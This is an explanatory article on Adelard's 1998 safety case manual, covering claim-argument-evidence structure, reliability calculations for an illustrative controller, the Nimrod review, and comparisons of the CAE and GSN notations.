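# Adelard's Safety Case Development Manual and its role in assurance case standards

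## What a safety case is and where Adelard's manual came from

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. The system may be a reactor, an oil platform, a railway or the software that controls part of one. Whoever builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or an independent assessor decides whether to believe it. Engineers who apply the same method to other properties, such as security or reliability, call the result an assurance case.

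The Adelard Safety Case Development Manual (ASCAD, hereafter "the manual") is a guide to writing safety cases. Adelard, a London consultancy, issued it in 1998. In its method, the writer makes claims about the system, produces evidence, and spells out the argument that connects the two. The Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation was later named after these three ideas, and international standards for assurance cases now use them too.

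### Claim, argument and evidence

*Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026), a set of slides from Adelard, uses the example of whether a car is roadworthy. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, here "this car is roadworthy". The evidence is a certificate showing that the car passed its MOT, Britain's annual vehicle test, in April 2026. The certificate only covers the car's condition on the day of the test, so an argument has to connect it to the claim. The argument is that a qualified tester checked the brakes, tyres and lights against a national standard, that a car that meets the standard is fit for the road, and that nothing has gone wrong with the car since.

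Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find. The car in Stroud's example passed, but the tester noted a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp. Anyone relying on the certificate in June would want to know whether the owner had dealt with the tyre.

In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) use "evidence" more broadly than usual. The term covers established facts, assumptions, and sub-claims supported by a lower-level argument. "The tyres are sound" is a claim when the tester measures the tread to support it, and becomes evidence when the owner uses it to argue that the whole car is roadworthy. A large safety case can therefore have a short argument at the top and a hierarchy of smaller cases underneath.

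The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had described a similar structure in *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. In his model, a person supports a claim with grounds (which Toulmin called "data") and, if challenged, gives a warrant, the reason those grounds support the claim. The MOT certificate is the ground, and "cars that pass the MOT are normally fit for the road" is the warrant. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists the model's other three parts: backing, which supports the warrant; rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would fail; and a qualifier, which gives the strength of the claim. The nail in the tyre is a possible rebuttal, and "normally" is a qualifier.

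Writers disagree about how much the safety case owes to Toulmin. Hawkins, of the University of York, treats Toulmin's model as the foundation of every safety argument notation. But Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), of Adelard, say in *Safety and Assurance Cases* that their approach is similar to Toulmin's but was "developed somewhat independently". Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, thinks that Toulmin did influence some of the pioneers and that this was unfortunate. Toulmin wanted to handle disputes in fields like ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises. Rushby argues that to do this, Toulmin gave up the great convenience of logic, which is that one can check the reasoning without knowing anything about the subject.

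Rushby would make every step from sub-claims to a claim strictly deductive, like a step in a proof, so that the only doubt is about the evidence. A reviewer who follows Toulmin must also question the warrants, which in engineering are often judgements. Rushby admits that it is not yet known whether the stricter rule is workable for real systems.

### Who asks for a safety case, and why

In 1998 Bishop and Bloomfield named military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that explicitly required safety cases. They added that other standards required something equivalent under another name, such as the "functional safety assessment" in the draft of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. By 2010, however, they listed the lack of a safety case requirement among that standard's faults. Other fields have since added requirements. Britain's health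 service began to require safety cases for health software in 2012, and the law on high-rise housing changed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Stroud describes the new duty on higher-risk residential buildings as "effectively a system safety case".

Accounts differ on where the idea began. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) traces it to the nuclear industry, Hawkins starts with the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and Stroud starts with the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform. The British legal history, which Rushby recounts at some length, is consistent with all three. Until the 1970s, British safety law consisted largely of detailed rules. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that regulations should set goals instead of methods, and that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it. Chemical accidents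 later killed 28 people at Flixborough in England and released a cloud of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. The European Community then required hazardous plants to produce a "safety report" covering their dangerous substances, their management and the accidents they might have.

Offshore oil stayed under the older regime until 1988, when an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change. However, an industry changes many things at once after such a disaster, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to safety cases.

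Bloomfield and Bishop make three complaints about safety rules. A company that has followed the rules has done its legal duty, so if an accident happens anyway, the blame falls on whoever wrote them. Rules are also based on past experience, so they may fit a new technology badly or even make it more dangerous. And they reflect best practice at the time they were written, so they can eventually stop a company from doing better.

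DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, including holding reviews, writing documents and tracing tests back to requirements. The developer produces the evidence, but nobody has to explain why it is enough. A safety case adds that explanation. DO-178C lets a developer substitute a new technique if they give a rationale for it, but Rushby points out that this is hard when the guidelines contain no explicit rationale for their own methods.

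Still, the rules have a good record. Rushby knows of no serious airliner incident that investigators traced to faulty software rather than to faulty requirements for the software. A checklist works when a new system closely resembles many earlier ones, and the argument for safety cases is strongest for systems without such close precedents.

A safety case can also become the box-ticking exercise it was meant to replace. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and essentially a paperwork exercise. The review found that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. According to Hawkins, such failures also happen because engineers look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached, and because they start writing the safety case when the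 design can no longer change. Well before the Nimrod was lost, Adelard had warned against starting so late.

### From a reactor inquiry to a manual

Adelard has worked on the safety of computer-based systems since 1987 (Bloomfield, 2019, *Security Informed Safety*). Robin Bloomfield, one of its founders, is also a professor at City, University of London, and Peter Bishop was still its chief scientist in 2022. The cyber security company NCC Group bought Adelard on 21 April 2022. Adelard still described itself as part of NCC Group in May 2026. NCC Group's *FY26 trading update and new CEO appointed*, from October 2026, mentions the sale of another business, Escode, but not of Adelard.

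The manual's origins predate Adelard. Bloomfield, Bishop and their later colleague Peter Froome all took part in the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, where the computer-based system for shutting down the reactor was at issue. They first wrote down their ideas on how to justify such a system in SHIP, a research project funded by the European Union under its programme on major industrial hazards.

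SHIP aimed to assure the safety of an industrial plant even though its design might contain faults. Reliability engineers usually deal with parts that wear out, such as pumps, whose failure rate they can estimate from the history of other pumps. A mistake in a pump's design, however, is present in every copy from the first day. Software never wears out, so all its faults are design faults, and software engineers had already spent years learning to deal with them. The project's hypothesis, as Bishop and Bloomfield explained at a conference in 1995, was that the same techniques would work for complete plants. SHIP turned the safety case into a formal structure that covered both hardware and software, and joined it to a model of how a design fault leads to a dangerous failure.

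The British nuclear industry took the work further in a project called QUARC, part of its own safety research programme. Its funding came from the companies that ran the reactors and made the fuel, including Nuclear Electric, Scottish Nuclear and British Nuclear Fuels. The manual uses much of the industry's research with permission, including studies of how to keep a safety case up to date over decades and how to put a worst-case limit on a program's failure rate.

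Meanwhile, the ideas were entering Defence Standard 00-55, which set the Ministry of Defence's terms for buying safety-critical software. The 1989 draft required mathematical proof and statistical testing, and industry objected. The full standard of 1997 kept both but gave suppliers more freedom in how they justified their software, and in return required a software safety case. Bloomfield and Bishop call it the first standard to require one explicitly, and Adelard drafted that part. The standard also usually ranked direct evidence above indirect evidence, and quantitative evidence above qualitative judgement.

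The manual followed in 1998, written by Bloomfield, Bishop, Froome and C. C. M. Jones. Most of this history comes from Adelard's own people, and it sometimes flatters the firm. In 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop described the manual as still the only safety case development manual in existence, but their reference list included another with that title, published by the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol in 2006.

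Bishop and Bloomfield presented the method at a symposium in Birmingham in February 1998. They began with the cost of safety assessment, using the computer-based reactor protection system at Canada's Darlington nuclear station as an example. Assessing its software took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it did. The assessment also delayed the reactor's start-up, which lost many millions of dollars in income. They concluded that developers should plan the safety case along with the design and account for the cost of proving a design safe before choosing it.

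Darlington is good evidence that late assessment can be ruinously expensive, but weaker evidence that planning the safety case early saves money, since the paper gives no example of a comparable system that was cheaper for that reason. The paper also gives no source for the Darlington figures.

### What the manual covers

Adelard's *ASCAD Manual* page describes a general approach for many technologies but gives details only for computer-based command, control and protection systems. The manual covers writing a safety case for a new system, writing one retrospectively for a system already in service, and using commercial software whose development the team did not control. It is intended for people who write or assess safety cases, as well as designers, project managers and buyers.

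Adelard's definition of a safety case has changed over the years. The 1995 and 1998 papers both define it, in identical words, as a documented body of evidence that offers a "convincing and valid argument" that the system is safe enough for its application and environment. On the manual's page, the argument is "demonstrable and valid", and the system must be adequately safe "over its lifetime". However, Bloomfield and Bishop attribute the "convincing" version to the manual itself.

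The newer wording is better. Whether an argument is convincing depends on the reader, and a well-written case for a dangerous aircraft might convince many people. A demonstrable argument is one that somebody else can check. The mention of a lifetime rules out a case that was right when the system entered service but that nobody has revisited since. The method in the 1998 paper already covered this, as it required operators to keep gathering field evidence for their initial assumptions.

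The word "valid" is harder to defend in either version. In logic, an argument is valid only if true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Hawkins observes that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning they make their conclusion probable without proving it. Bishop and Bloomfield accept arguments from staff experience or compliance with quality standards, so they presumably mean something closer to "well reasoned".

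The manual is now free to individuals for study and commercial work, but Adelard keeps the copyright. Readers have to fill in a form to get the electronic copy and may not pass it on, and nobody may reproduce the text without written permission. Bishop and Bloomfield's papers contain the openly published account of the method, so the description below is based on them.

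## How the manual's method builds a safety case

### Claims about attributes

Nobody can test the claim "the system is safe" directly, so the writer first splits it into claims about attributes, the properties that safety depends on. Bishop and Bloomfield's 1998 list includes reliability, accuracy, response time, security, ease of maintenance and fail-safety, which means that the system ends up in a harmless state when something breaks. The writer picks the attributes that matter in the application. For example, a reactor shutdown system has to be accurate and fast, while a program that engineers use at their desks to calculate stresses in a structure has to be accurate but can be slow without endangering anyone.

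In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra recommend separating claims about the system from claims about the safety case itself, such as the claim that its evidence is trustworthy. For example, losing the test records does not make the system more dangerous, but it leaves less reason to believe that the system is safe.

### Three kinds of argument

The writer then chooses an argument for each claim. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer. Examples are a proof that a communications protocol can never deadlock and a demonstration that a chemical plant never holds enough of two substances to cause an explosion. A probabilistic argument uses statistics to reach a number, such as a failure rate. A qualitative argument relies on compliance with rules only indirectly linked to the claim, such as a quality standard or a requirement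 for experienced staff.

Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic to qualitative. The Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), has a similar ranking, with deductive arguments first and expert judgement last. In practice, the claim and the available evidence often determine the choice of argument, since some claims, such as that a system is easy to maintain, can't be proved mathematically.

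Most safety cases need more than one kind of reasoning. In their 1995 paper on SHIP, the research project behind the method, Bishop and Bloomfield proposed that each argument should use only one kind, and that the writer should convert any result of another kind before using it. For example, engineers might prove that a plant is safe as long as at least two of its feed pumps are available. The proof doesn't cover how often pumps break down, so somebody calculates that separately. If there is a 0.001 chance in any year that fewer than two pumps will be available, the writer can convert the proof into a claim that the plant has a 0.999 chance per year of operating safely.

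The conversion also works the other way. If engineers prove that a subsystem has no design faults, they enter its failure rate from design faults as zero in the probability calculation. This is riskier than the feed-pump conversion, because entering zero leaves no allowance for error in the proof, and the engineers may have proved the wrong thing.

### How a fault becomes a dangerous failure

SHIP's model of failure has five states. A newly developed system may be *perfect*, with no design faults. More often it has faults but is in the *OK* state, working correctly because nothing has triggered them yet. When an input triggers a fault, the system becomes *erroneous*, meaning that some of its values are wrong. It may go back to OK, for instance if the next calculation overwrites the wrong value. It may go to the *safe* state, if a monitor detects the error and shuts the plant down. Otherwise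 it goes to the *dangerous* state.

How often errors occur depends on how people use the system as well as on how many faults it has. A fault has no effect until an input reaches it, so a program can run for years at one factory and fail in its first week at another. The SHIP paper sets out four strategies for a safety case, each dealing with a different part of the model.

| Strategy | Part of the model | Typical evidence |
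|---|---|---|
| Fault elimination | Raises the chance that the system is perfect | Formal proof, reviews, a simple design |
| Reducing error activation | Makes the step from OK to erroneous rarer | Testing under expected use, avoiding changes in use |
| Failure containment | Makes an erroneous system more likely to return to OK or reach the safe state | Fail-safe design, tests with deliberately injected faults |
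| Failure estimation | Measures the rate from OK to dangerous, treating the system as a black box | Reliability testing, operating records |

Bishop and Bloomfield applied the model to an existing safety case for a nuclear pressure vessel, the steel container that holds a reactor's core. The vessel starts out sound and becomes faulty when a crack grows through ageing or after an abnormal event. Good manufacturing makes cracks less likely, and inspectors look for them before and during service. A crack that grows large enough to leak puts the vessel in the erroneous state. Leak detectors then trigger a shutdown, which is the safe state. The dangerous state is a catastrophic failure of the vessel, judged "incredible" in the original case.

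That judgement depends on two sub-claims from fracture mechanics and metallurgy: that fast fractures cannot occur, and that the vessel always leaks before it breaks. If the second is false, the leak detectors may have nothing to detect until the vessel bursts. Periodic inspection might still find the crack in time, and the case has a separate argument based on the good record of similar vessels. The example shows that a model from software engineering can describe a steel vessel. It is weaker evidence that the model helps people write safety cases, because this case already existed.

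### A worked example

The calculation is easier to follow for an industrial controller. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe a real product. Suppose that the controller enters the erroneous state at most 0.01 times a year, and that at least 99% of these errors end in the safe state. At most 1% of them are then dangerous, so the rate of dangerous failures is at most

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

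or one in 10,000 years. This is a failure containment argument, with test evidence to limit the number of errors.

Each figure needs its own evidence. If each controller averaged 0.01 errors a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* unit-years (one unit-year is one controller running for a year) would be e^(−0.01*T*), or about 5% for 300 unit-years. So if 100 controllers run for three years without an error, the engineers can have 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01. They also have to log errors that corrected themselves, which users may never notice.

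For the other figure, the engineers inject faults and observe the outcomes. If only 99% of errors ended safely, the chance of 299 safe outcomes in a row would be 0.99^299, just under 5%. So 299 representative injections with no unsafe outcome give 95% confidence that at least 99% of errors end safely. Each bound carries 5% doubt, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence, whether or not the two doubts are independent.

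An engineer who treated the controller as a black box would need about 23,000 unit-years without a dangerous failure to show the same figure of 0.0001 with 90% confidence. Splitting the claim avoids most of that testing, but the result now depends on the injected faults being representative. They may not be, because engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, and real design faults are usually unanticipated.

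The SHIP team also looked at field data on controllers. For a small model that sold thousands of units a year, the manufacturer fixed a number of faults in the first year after release and none in the second. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest that the design may by then have been effectively perfect. The manufacturer fixed more faults in later years, which they suspect came from new features. For a large, complex controller, the number of fixes hardly changed from year to year. It sold fewer units, so users found its faults more slowly, and there was more in it to go wrong. A product like the small controller would reach 300 unit-years well within its first year, but those unit-years are evidence only about the version running at the time, because a later feature can introduce a new fault.

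### Argument legs

Any argument may contain a mistake that its writer missed. The method therefore supports important claims with two or more argument legs, which are separate lines of argument, each meant to be enough on its own. Bishop and Bloomfield compare this to plant design. If a plant has two different protection systems, one argument for each is enough, but a single system needs two. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B had two legs, one about the quality of the development process and the other about the finished program.

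A second leg helps less if it shares flaws with the first. If each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, both are unsound 1% of the time, so adding the second leg cuts the risk to a tenth. But if half of each leg's 10% comes from a shared flaw, such as a mistake in a specification that both rely on, that flaw makes both legs unsound 5% of the time. Separate flaws coincide in roughly another 0.3% of cases, so both legs are unsound about 5.3% of the time, and the second leg only roughly halves the risk.

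*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004; first presented in 2003) works this out in more detail. It begins with a single argument leg, in which a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they do, the doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%, and further testing cannot bring it below 1%.

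The next example has two testing legs, each with 10% doubt from the evidence and 10% doubt about the assumptions. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. Adding the other raises this to 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, and to 89.1% if the chance is 1%. If the assumptions always fail together, the second leg does not increase confidence.

Combining a mathematical proof with testing does much better. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, the proof alone gives 90% confidence, testing alone gives 81%, and the two together give 98.1%. But that figure requires the two sets of assumptions to be independent, which they think is unlikely. Engineers who discover that their tests didn't match real use have reason to wonder whether they also misunderstood the specification. The paper also mentions a study of physics, where researchers worldwide checked each other's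 work but were still overconfident about their measurements of constants like the speed of light for more than a century.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a fuller model of an argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on mathematically verifying that a program meets its specification. In one example, the remaining doubt was about 12% with either leg alone and 4.5% with both. That is a large improvement, though multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.

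They also found an example in which additional favourable evidence lowered confidence in a claim. Successful testing alone gave the assessor 99.96% confidence, but this fell to 96.7% when the program also passed verification.

This happens because the assessor initially thought the program had only about a 1% chance of being flawless, even with a correct specification. Flawed programs almost never pass verification against a correct specification, so a pass was unlikely if the specification was correct. In the model, any program will pass against a wrong specification. The pass therefore raised the assessor's probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts, and they admit that some of the numbers look unrealistic, such as the assessor's near-certainty at the start that the specification was right.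 The example does show that an assessor cannot judge an argument just by how many legs it has.

### Building the case along with the system

For a large project, Bishop and Bloomfield arrange smaller safety cases in layers. The top layer sets a target for the plant, such as a maximum probability of an accident. The writer turns this target into failure rates and other requirements for each safety function, then for the computer system that carries out the function, and finally for that system's hardware and software. A customer can require a subcontractor, by contract, to deliver a safety case for its subsystem.

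The writer must be able to trace each requirement to the design features that meet it. A security requirement might lead to passwords, encryption and an isolated network, and an availability requirement to redundant channels and software that takes a vote among them. These features can introduce new problems; the voting software, for example, may be wrong. *Safety Justification Frameworks* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) therefore adds, at each level of the design, a claim that the engineers have found and dealt with any new hazards.

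Adding layers also lowers confidence. If a claim needs ten independent sub-claims to be true, and the assessor has 95% confidence in each, the confidence that all ten are true is only about 60%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, in which every claim had to hold, and suggests using several diverse sub-arguments as a possible improvement.

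In the manual's method, "design for assessment" means considering the cost of the safety case before choosing a design. The team sketches a few candidate designs, looks for hazards in each and drafts a preliminary safety case. It then compares the credibility of the designs' safety arguments and their total cost, including decades of maintenance. Bishop and Bloomfield's rules of thumb are to keep the design simple, avoid novelty and make sure evidence will be easy to get. This advice is sensible, but the method is more useful for complex or unfamiliar designs.

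The safety case then develops with the system. For the controller, the outline case would contain the 0.01 and the 99% as targets. During development, the engineers would replace these targets with results from testing and fault injection. If an assumption remained plausible but unverified when the system was ready, the regulator could accept it conditionally and list "areas of concern" for the operator to monitor. In service, the operator would collect failure reports to check the assumptions and revise the case whenever the system changed.

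The finished document starts by describing the system's operating environment, safety requirements and architecture. It gives at least one safety argument for each requirement, with the supporting assumptions and evidence, and does the same for the subsystems. It also covers maintenance and long-term support, and includes evidence that the project managed quality and safety properly. A status section lists unresolved hazards and other outstanding concerns.

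### The Nimrod Review and late safety cases

In 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield warned against late safety cases because they cause delay and expense. They blamed many unacceptable cases on the attitude that a safety case is a "bolt-on" accessory. The loss of the Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed that a late safety case could also be wrong about the main danger.

The Nimrod aircraft dated from the 1960s, and work on its safety case began in 2001. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the official review's finding that the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The same passage describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire after refuelling in the air, when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

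Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, told nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and few people there knew the case existed. When the manufacturers handed it over as complete, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case never addressed the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes.

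In SHIP's terms, "it has flown for 30 years" is a failure estimation argument, with the weakness that the model predicts. The aircraft was ageing, and the air force had been flying it much harder since the late 1990s, so its early record was a poor guide to its current risk. That record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

The Nimrod example only partly supports the warning about bolt-on cases, because a safety case for a forty-year-old aircraft has to be late, and the manual covers retrospective cases. Whether such a case helps depends on how it is written. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York that trying to reconstruct the case the designers should have written does more harm than good. They would start from how people operate the aircraft now, look for hazards and decide which to fix first. For old equipment with no safety case, the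 ministry's current guidance similarly calls for a review of the likely hazards that draws on accident and defect records and even anecdotes.

Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general. He said they were too long, that consultants who knew little about the equipment wrote many of them, and that the writers set out to argue that a system was safe when they should have asked how it might be unsafe. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints several years earlier. Sujan et al. (2016) add a more basic objection from Nancy Leveson and Rena Steinzor, who found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

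The usual reply is that these are faults of bad safety cases, and Haddon-Cave largely agrees. He called safety cases "invaluable" in his speech, and his review recommended keeping them but making them shorter and having the services write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming safety. Adelard addresses that last problem through critical review. Bishop and colleagues argued in 2012 that confidence in a case comes from people challenging it and looking for evidence against it.

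These replies answer the complaints about poor practice better than those of Leveson and Steinzor. If every failure counts as a badly written case, no accident can count against the method. Haddon-Cave's support is a judgement based on investigation, and it doesn't compare industries that use safety cases with those that don't.

The government acted on part of the review in December 2009, when the Defence Secretary announced a new military aviation authority and changes to airworthiness management (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). But the ministry did not adopt the new name throughout. In 2024 ASEMS still used "safety case", with almost the same definition that Haddon-Cave had wanted to replace, and contractors were still expected to write many of them. However, it told contractors not to work in isolation and told reviewers to try to refute the arguments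 throughout the system's life. It also allowed a safety case to conclude that a system is "not safe enough".

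## How CAE compares with the Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers can write a safety argument as prose, but many prefer to draw it, with a box for each claim and lines to whatever supports it. The two best-known notations for this are Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which grew out of Adelard's method, and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York.

### York's notation and its elements

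York researchers began developing GSN in the early 1990s. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, describes problems in the safety cases they had studied in industry. Many contained a convincing argument, but the researchers always had to add notes and cross-references before they could follow it. Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) later reprinted a real example, a passage on warning hazards that is hard to understand without consulting two other documents.

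Researchers at York drew the argument as a hierarchy of goals, with the evidence attached. John McDermid's group built a prototype program for this, the Safety Argument Manager, which could also run safety analyses. At that stage a goal was a requirement that the system had to meet, usually with an "owner" such as a customer or regulator. GSN now uses "goal" to mean a claim.

Tim Kelly developed the notation further in a doctoral thesis, and its users agreed on a common standard in 2011. The current edition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation, and Adelard is among the standard's contributors. GSN has six core elements:

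- A goal (a rectangle) states a claim.
- A strategy (a parallelogram) describes how a group of sub-goals supports a goal.
- A solution (a circle) refers to an item of evidence.
- Context gives a definition, a limit on scope or a reference to a document.
- An assumption is a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A justification explains why the writer chose a particular goal or strategy.

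A small hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the writer has not argued for it yet.

CAE has fewer types of element than GSN. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists only the three in its name, and the argument node is optional. The writer may link sub-claims directly to a claim if the intended readers will easily see why they support it. GSN writers may also leave out the strategy. Omitting the reasoning saves space, but two readers may imagine different reasons for the same step without realising that they disagree. CAE also has no separate element for context, so definitions and limits on scope go into the text of the claim.

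### The controller in both notations

The industrial controller's argument looks like this in each notation.

| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.0001 dangerous failures a year | Top goal | Top claim |
| What "controller" and "dangerous" mean | Context beside the goal | Text inside the claim |
| Multiply the error rate by the dangerous fraction | Strategy | Argument node |
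| At most 0.01 errors a year | Sub-goal | Sub-claim |
| At least 99% of errors end safely | Sub-goal | Sub-claim |
| Field trial report and fault-injection report | Two solutions | Two evidence nodes |
| Test inputs match real use | Assumption beside the strategy | Text in the argument node, or another sub-claim |

The two diagrams have nearly the same structure. The main difference is how they show the assumption about test inputs. In GSN, a reviewer sees an oval marked "A" beside the strategy, and under the standard the assumption applies to everything below the strategy, including both test reports. In CAE, the reviewer may have to read the text of the argument node to find the assumption.

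However, GSN doesn't allow evidence beneath an assumption. If the makers have compared their test inputs with records from customers' factories, they should turn the assumption into a goal and attach the comparison as evidence. GSN makes assumptions easy to see, but it also gives writers an accepted way to leave them unproved.

Neither CAE nor GSN does the multiplication. If a later trial raised the estimated error rate to 0.02 a year, somebody could update the box for that rate and leave the top claim at 0.0001, and both diagrams would still look correct. The makers' 90% confidence in the result also appears only as text in both diagrams.

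A second argument leg is hard to represent in GSN. Suppose the makers add the black-box argument, with 23,000 unit-years of operation and no dangerous failure. Either leg should be enough on its own, but under the GSN standard, a goal with two strategies needs both. A reader who follows the standard would think that losing the operating records invalidates the case, when it only removes a backup. GSN has a symbol for alternatives, but it is for reusable patterns, and writers have to resolve the choice before they deliver the finished argument. They therefore have to explain in words that either leg is enough.

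### Context, modules and patterns

York argues for a separate context element on the grounds that nobody can argue for safety without a context. Kelly points out that even a house brick is unsafe if someone misuses it. Drawing the context also avoids repetition, because it applies to the whole argument below the goal.

Engineers can read a context box in different ways. Suppose the box beside the controller's top goal cites a design document. One reader takes this to define the argument's subject as controllers built to that design. Another takes it as a claim that the installed controllers match the design, and assumes that somebody has checked. If the factory's controllers run different software, the first reader knows that the argument may not cover them, while the second is falsely reassured. The standard allows both readings, because it describes context as supplementary information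 but also states that a contextual statement "makes an assertion".

Context boxes also take up space. In a control system example from an early edition of the standard, 8 of the 22 boxes hold context, assumptions or justifications.

GSN has a stronger advantage in large cases, which several companies may write together. Engineers can divide a GSN argument into modules and cite a claim from one module in another as an "away goal". A factory that buys the controller could cite the makers' top goal this way. Under the standard, whoever makes the link asserts that the contexts of the two arguments are consistent. If the makers' context limits the controller to indoor use and the factory mounts it outside, that assertion is false, and a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the two context boxes. Adelard's basic definition of CAE has no such rules, so users depend on what their software provides.

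GSN also has patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks to fill in. The controller's argument could become a pattern for any device that has a known error rate and a monitor to catch errors. SCSC asks for each pattern to have notes that explain, among other things, when it applies, because a writer can fill in every blank correctly and still use the wrong pattern.

Sources disagree on how much the differences between CAE and GSN matter. Emmet (2011), in *OMG*, a set of slides from Adelard, sees only "minor differences in emphasis" between the notations. He had also contributed to the GSN standard, so he was familiar with GSN. The Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, similarly calls them "two similar techniques". By contrast, *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) credits GSN with a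 finer breakdown of arguments, as well as modules and patterns.

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the notations differently, describing CAE as a simple, traceable tree and GSN as a richer graph. That contrast is doubtful because in both notations one claim can support several others, and the diagram is then no longer a tree. Emmet is mostly right about small arguments like the controller's. For a case with many authors, GSN's published rules for modules are a real advantage.

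### CAE Blocks and side-claims

Adelard later made CAE stricter. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, called CAE Blocks. There are five:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by component or by operating mode.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as a model of it.
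- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "safe" becomes "at most 0.0001 dangerous failures a year".
- Calculation works out one value from others.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to its evidence.

A block usually includes a side-claim, which states why the step is justified. Suppose a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. These add up to 9, but the claim follows only if passing data between the subsystems takes no more than 1 millisecond. That condition is the side-claim, and it needs evidence like any other claim.

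The controller's multiplication becomes a calculation block. If *E* is the number of errors per year and *F* is the fraction of errors that are dangerous, then the rate of dangerous failures is

*D* = *E* × *F*.

The sub-claims are that *E* and *F* are each at most 0.01, and the parent claim is that *D* is at most 0.0001. The side-claim is that every dangerous failure begins with an error and that *E* and *F* describe the same kinds of errors.

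If the side-claim is true, the result follows by multiplication. But *E* comes from normal use and *F* from injected faults. If 3% of real errors are dangerous, the limit should be 0.0003, and checking the multiplication won't reveal this. A GSN writer could put the same condition in a sub-goal or an assumption, but nothing in GSN prompts the writer to look for it at every step.

### Doubts and counter-evidence in Assurance 2.0

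In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) built a more demanding method on these blocks. They keep Rushby's rule that every reasoning step should be deductive, and use side-claims to close any gap between the sub-claims and the parent claim. If that seems impossible, the writer must acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

The main example is close to the controller's test reports. An analyst first infers a certain reliability directly from a report that the system passed a number of tests. The analyst then separates the reported fact from the conclusion about reliability and notices that the fact is too weak, because almost any system will eventually pass that many tests if failures along the way are ignored. The claim must therefore be that the system passed the tests in succession, with no other failures. The controller's makers need the same correction, since engineers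 who injected 320 faults and saw 21 unsafe outcomes could truthfully report 299 safe ones.

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the fact the "measured claim" and the conclusion the "useful claim". For the field trial, the measured claim is that 300 unit-years passed with no recorded errors, and the useful claim is that the controller makes at most 0.01 errors a year. A substitution block connects them, and the assumption that test inputs match real use becomes part of the block's side-claim, where it can have its own evidence.

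This also changes the confidence calculation, because the makers took the match with real use for granted when they arrived at 90%. If an assessor is only 95% sure of the match, the guaranteed confidence falls to 85%.

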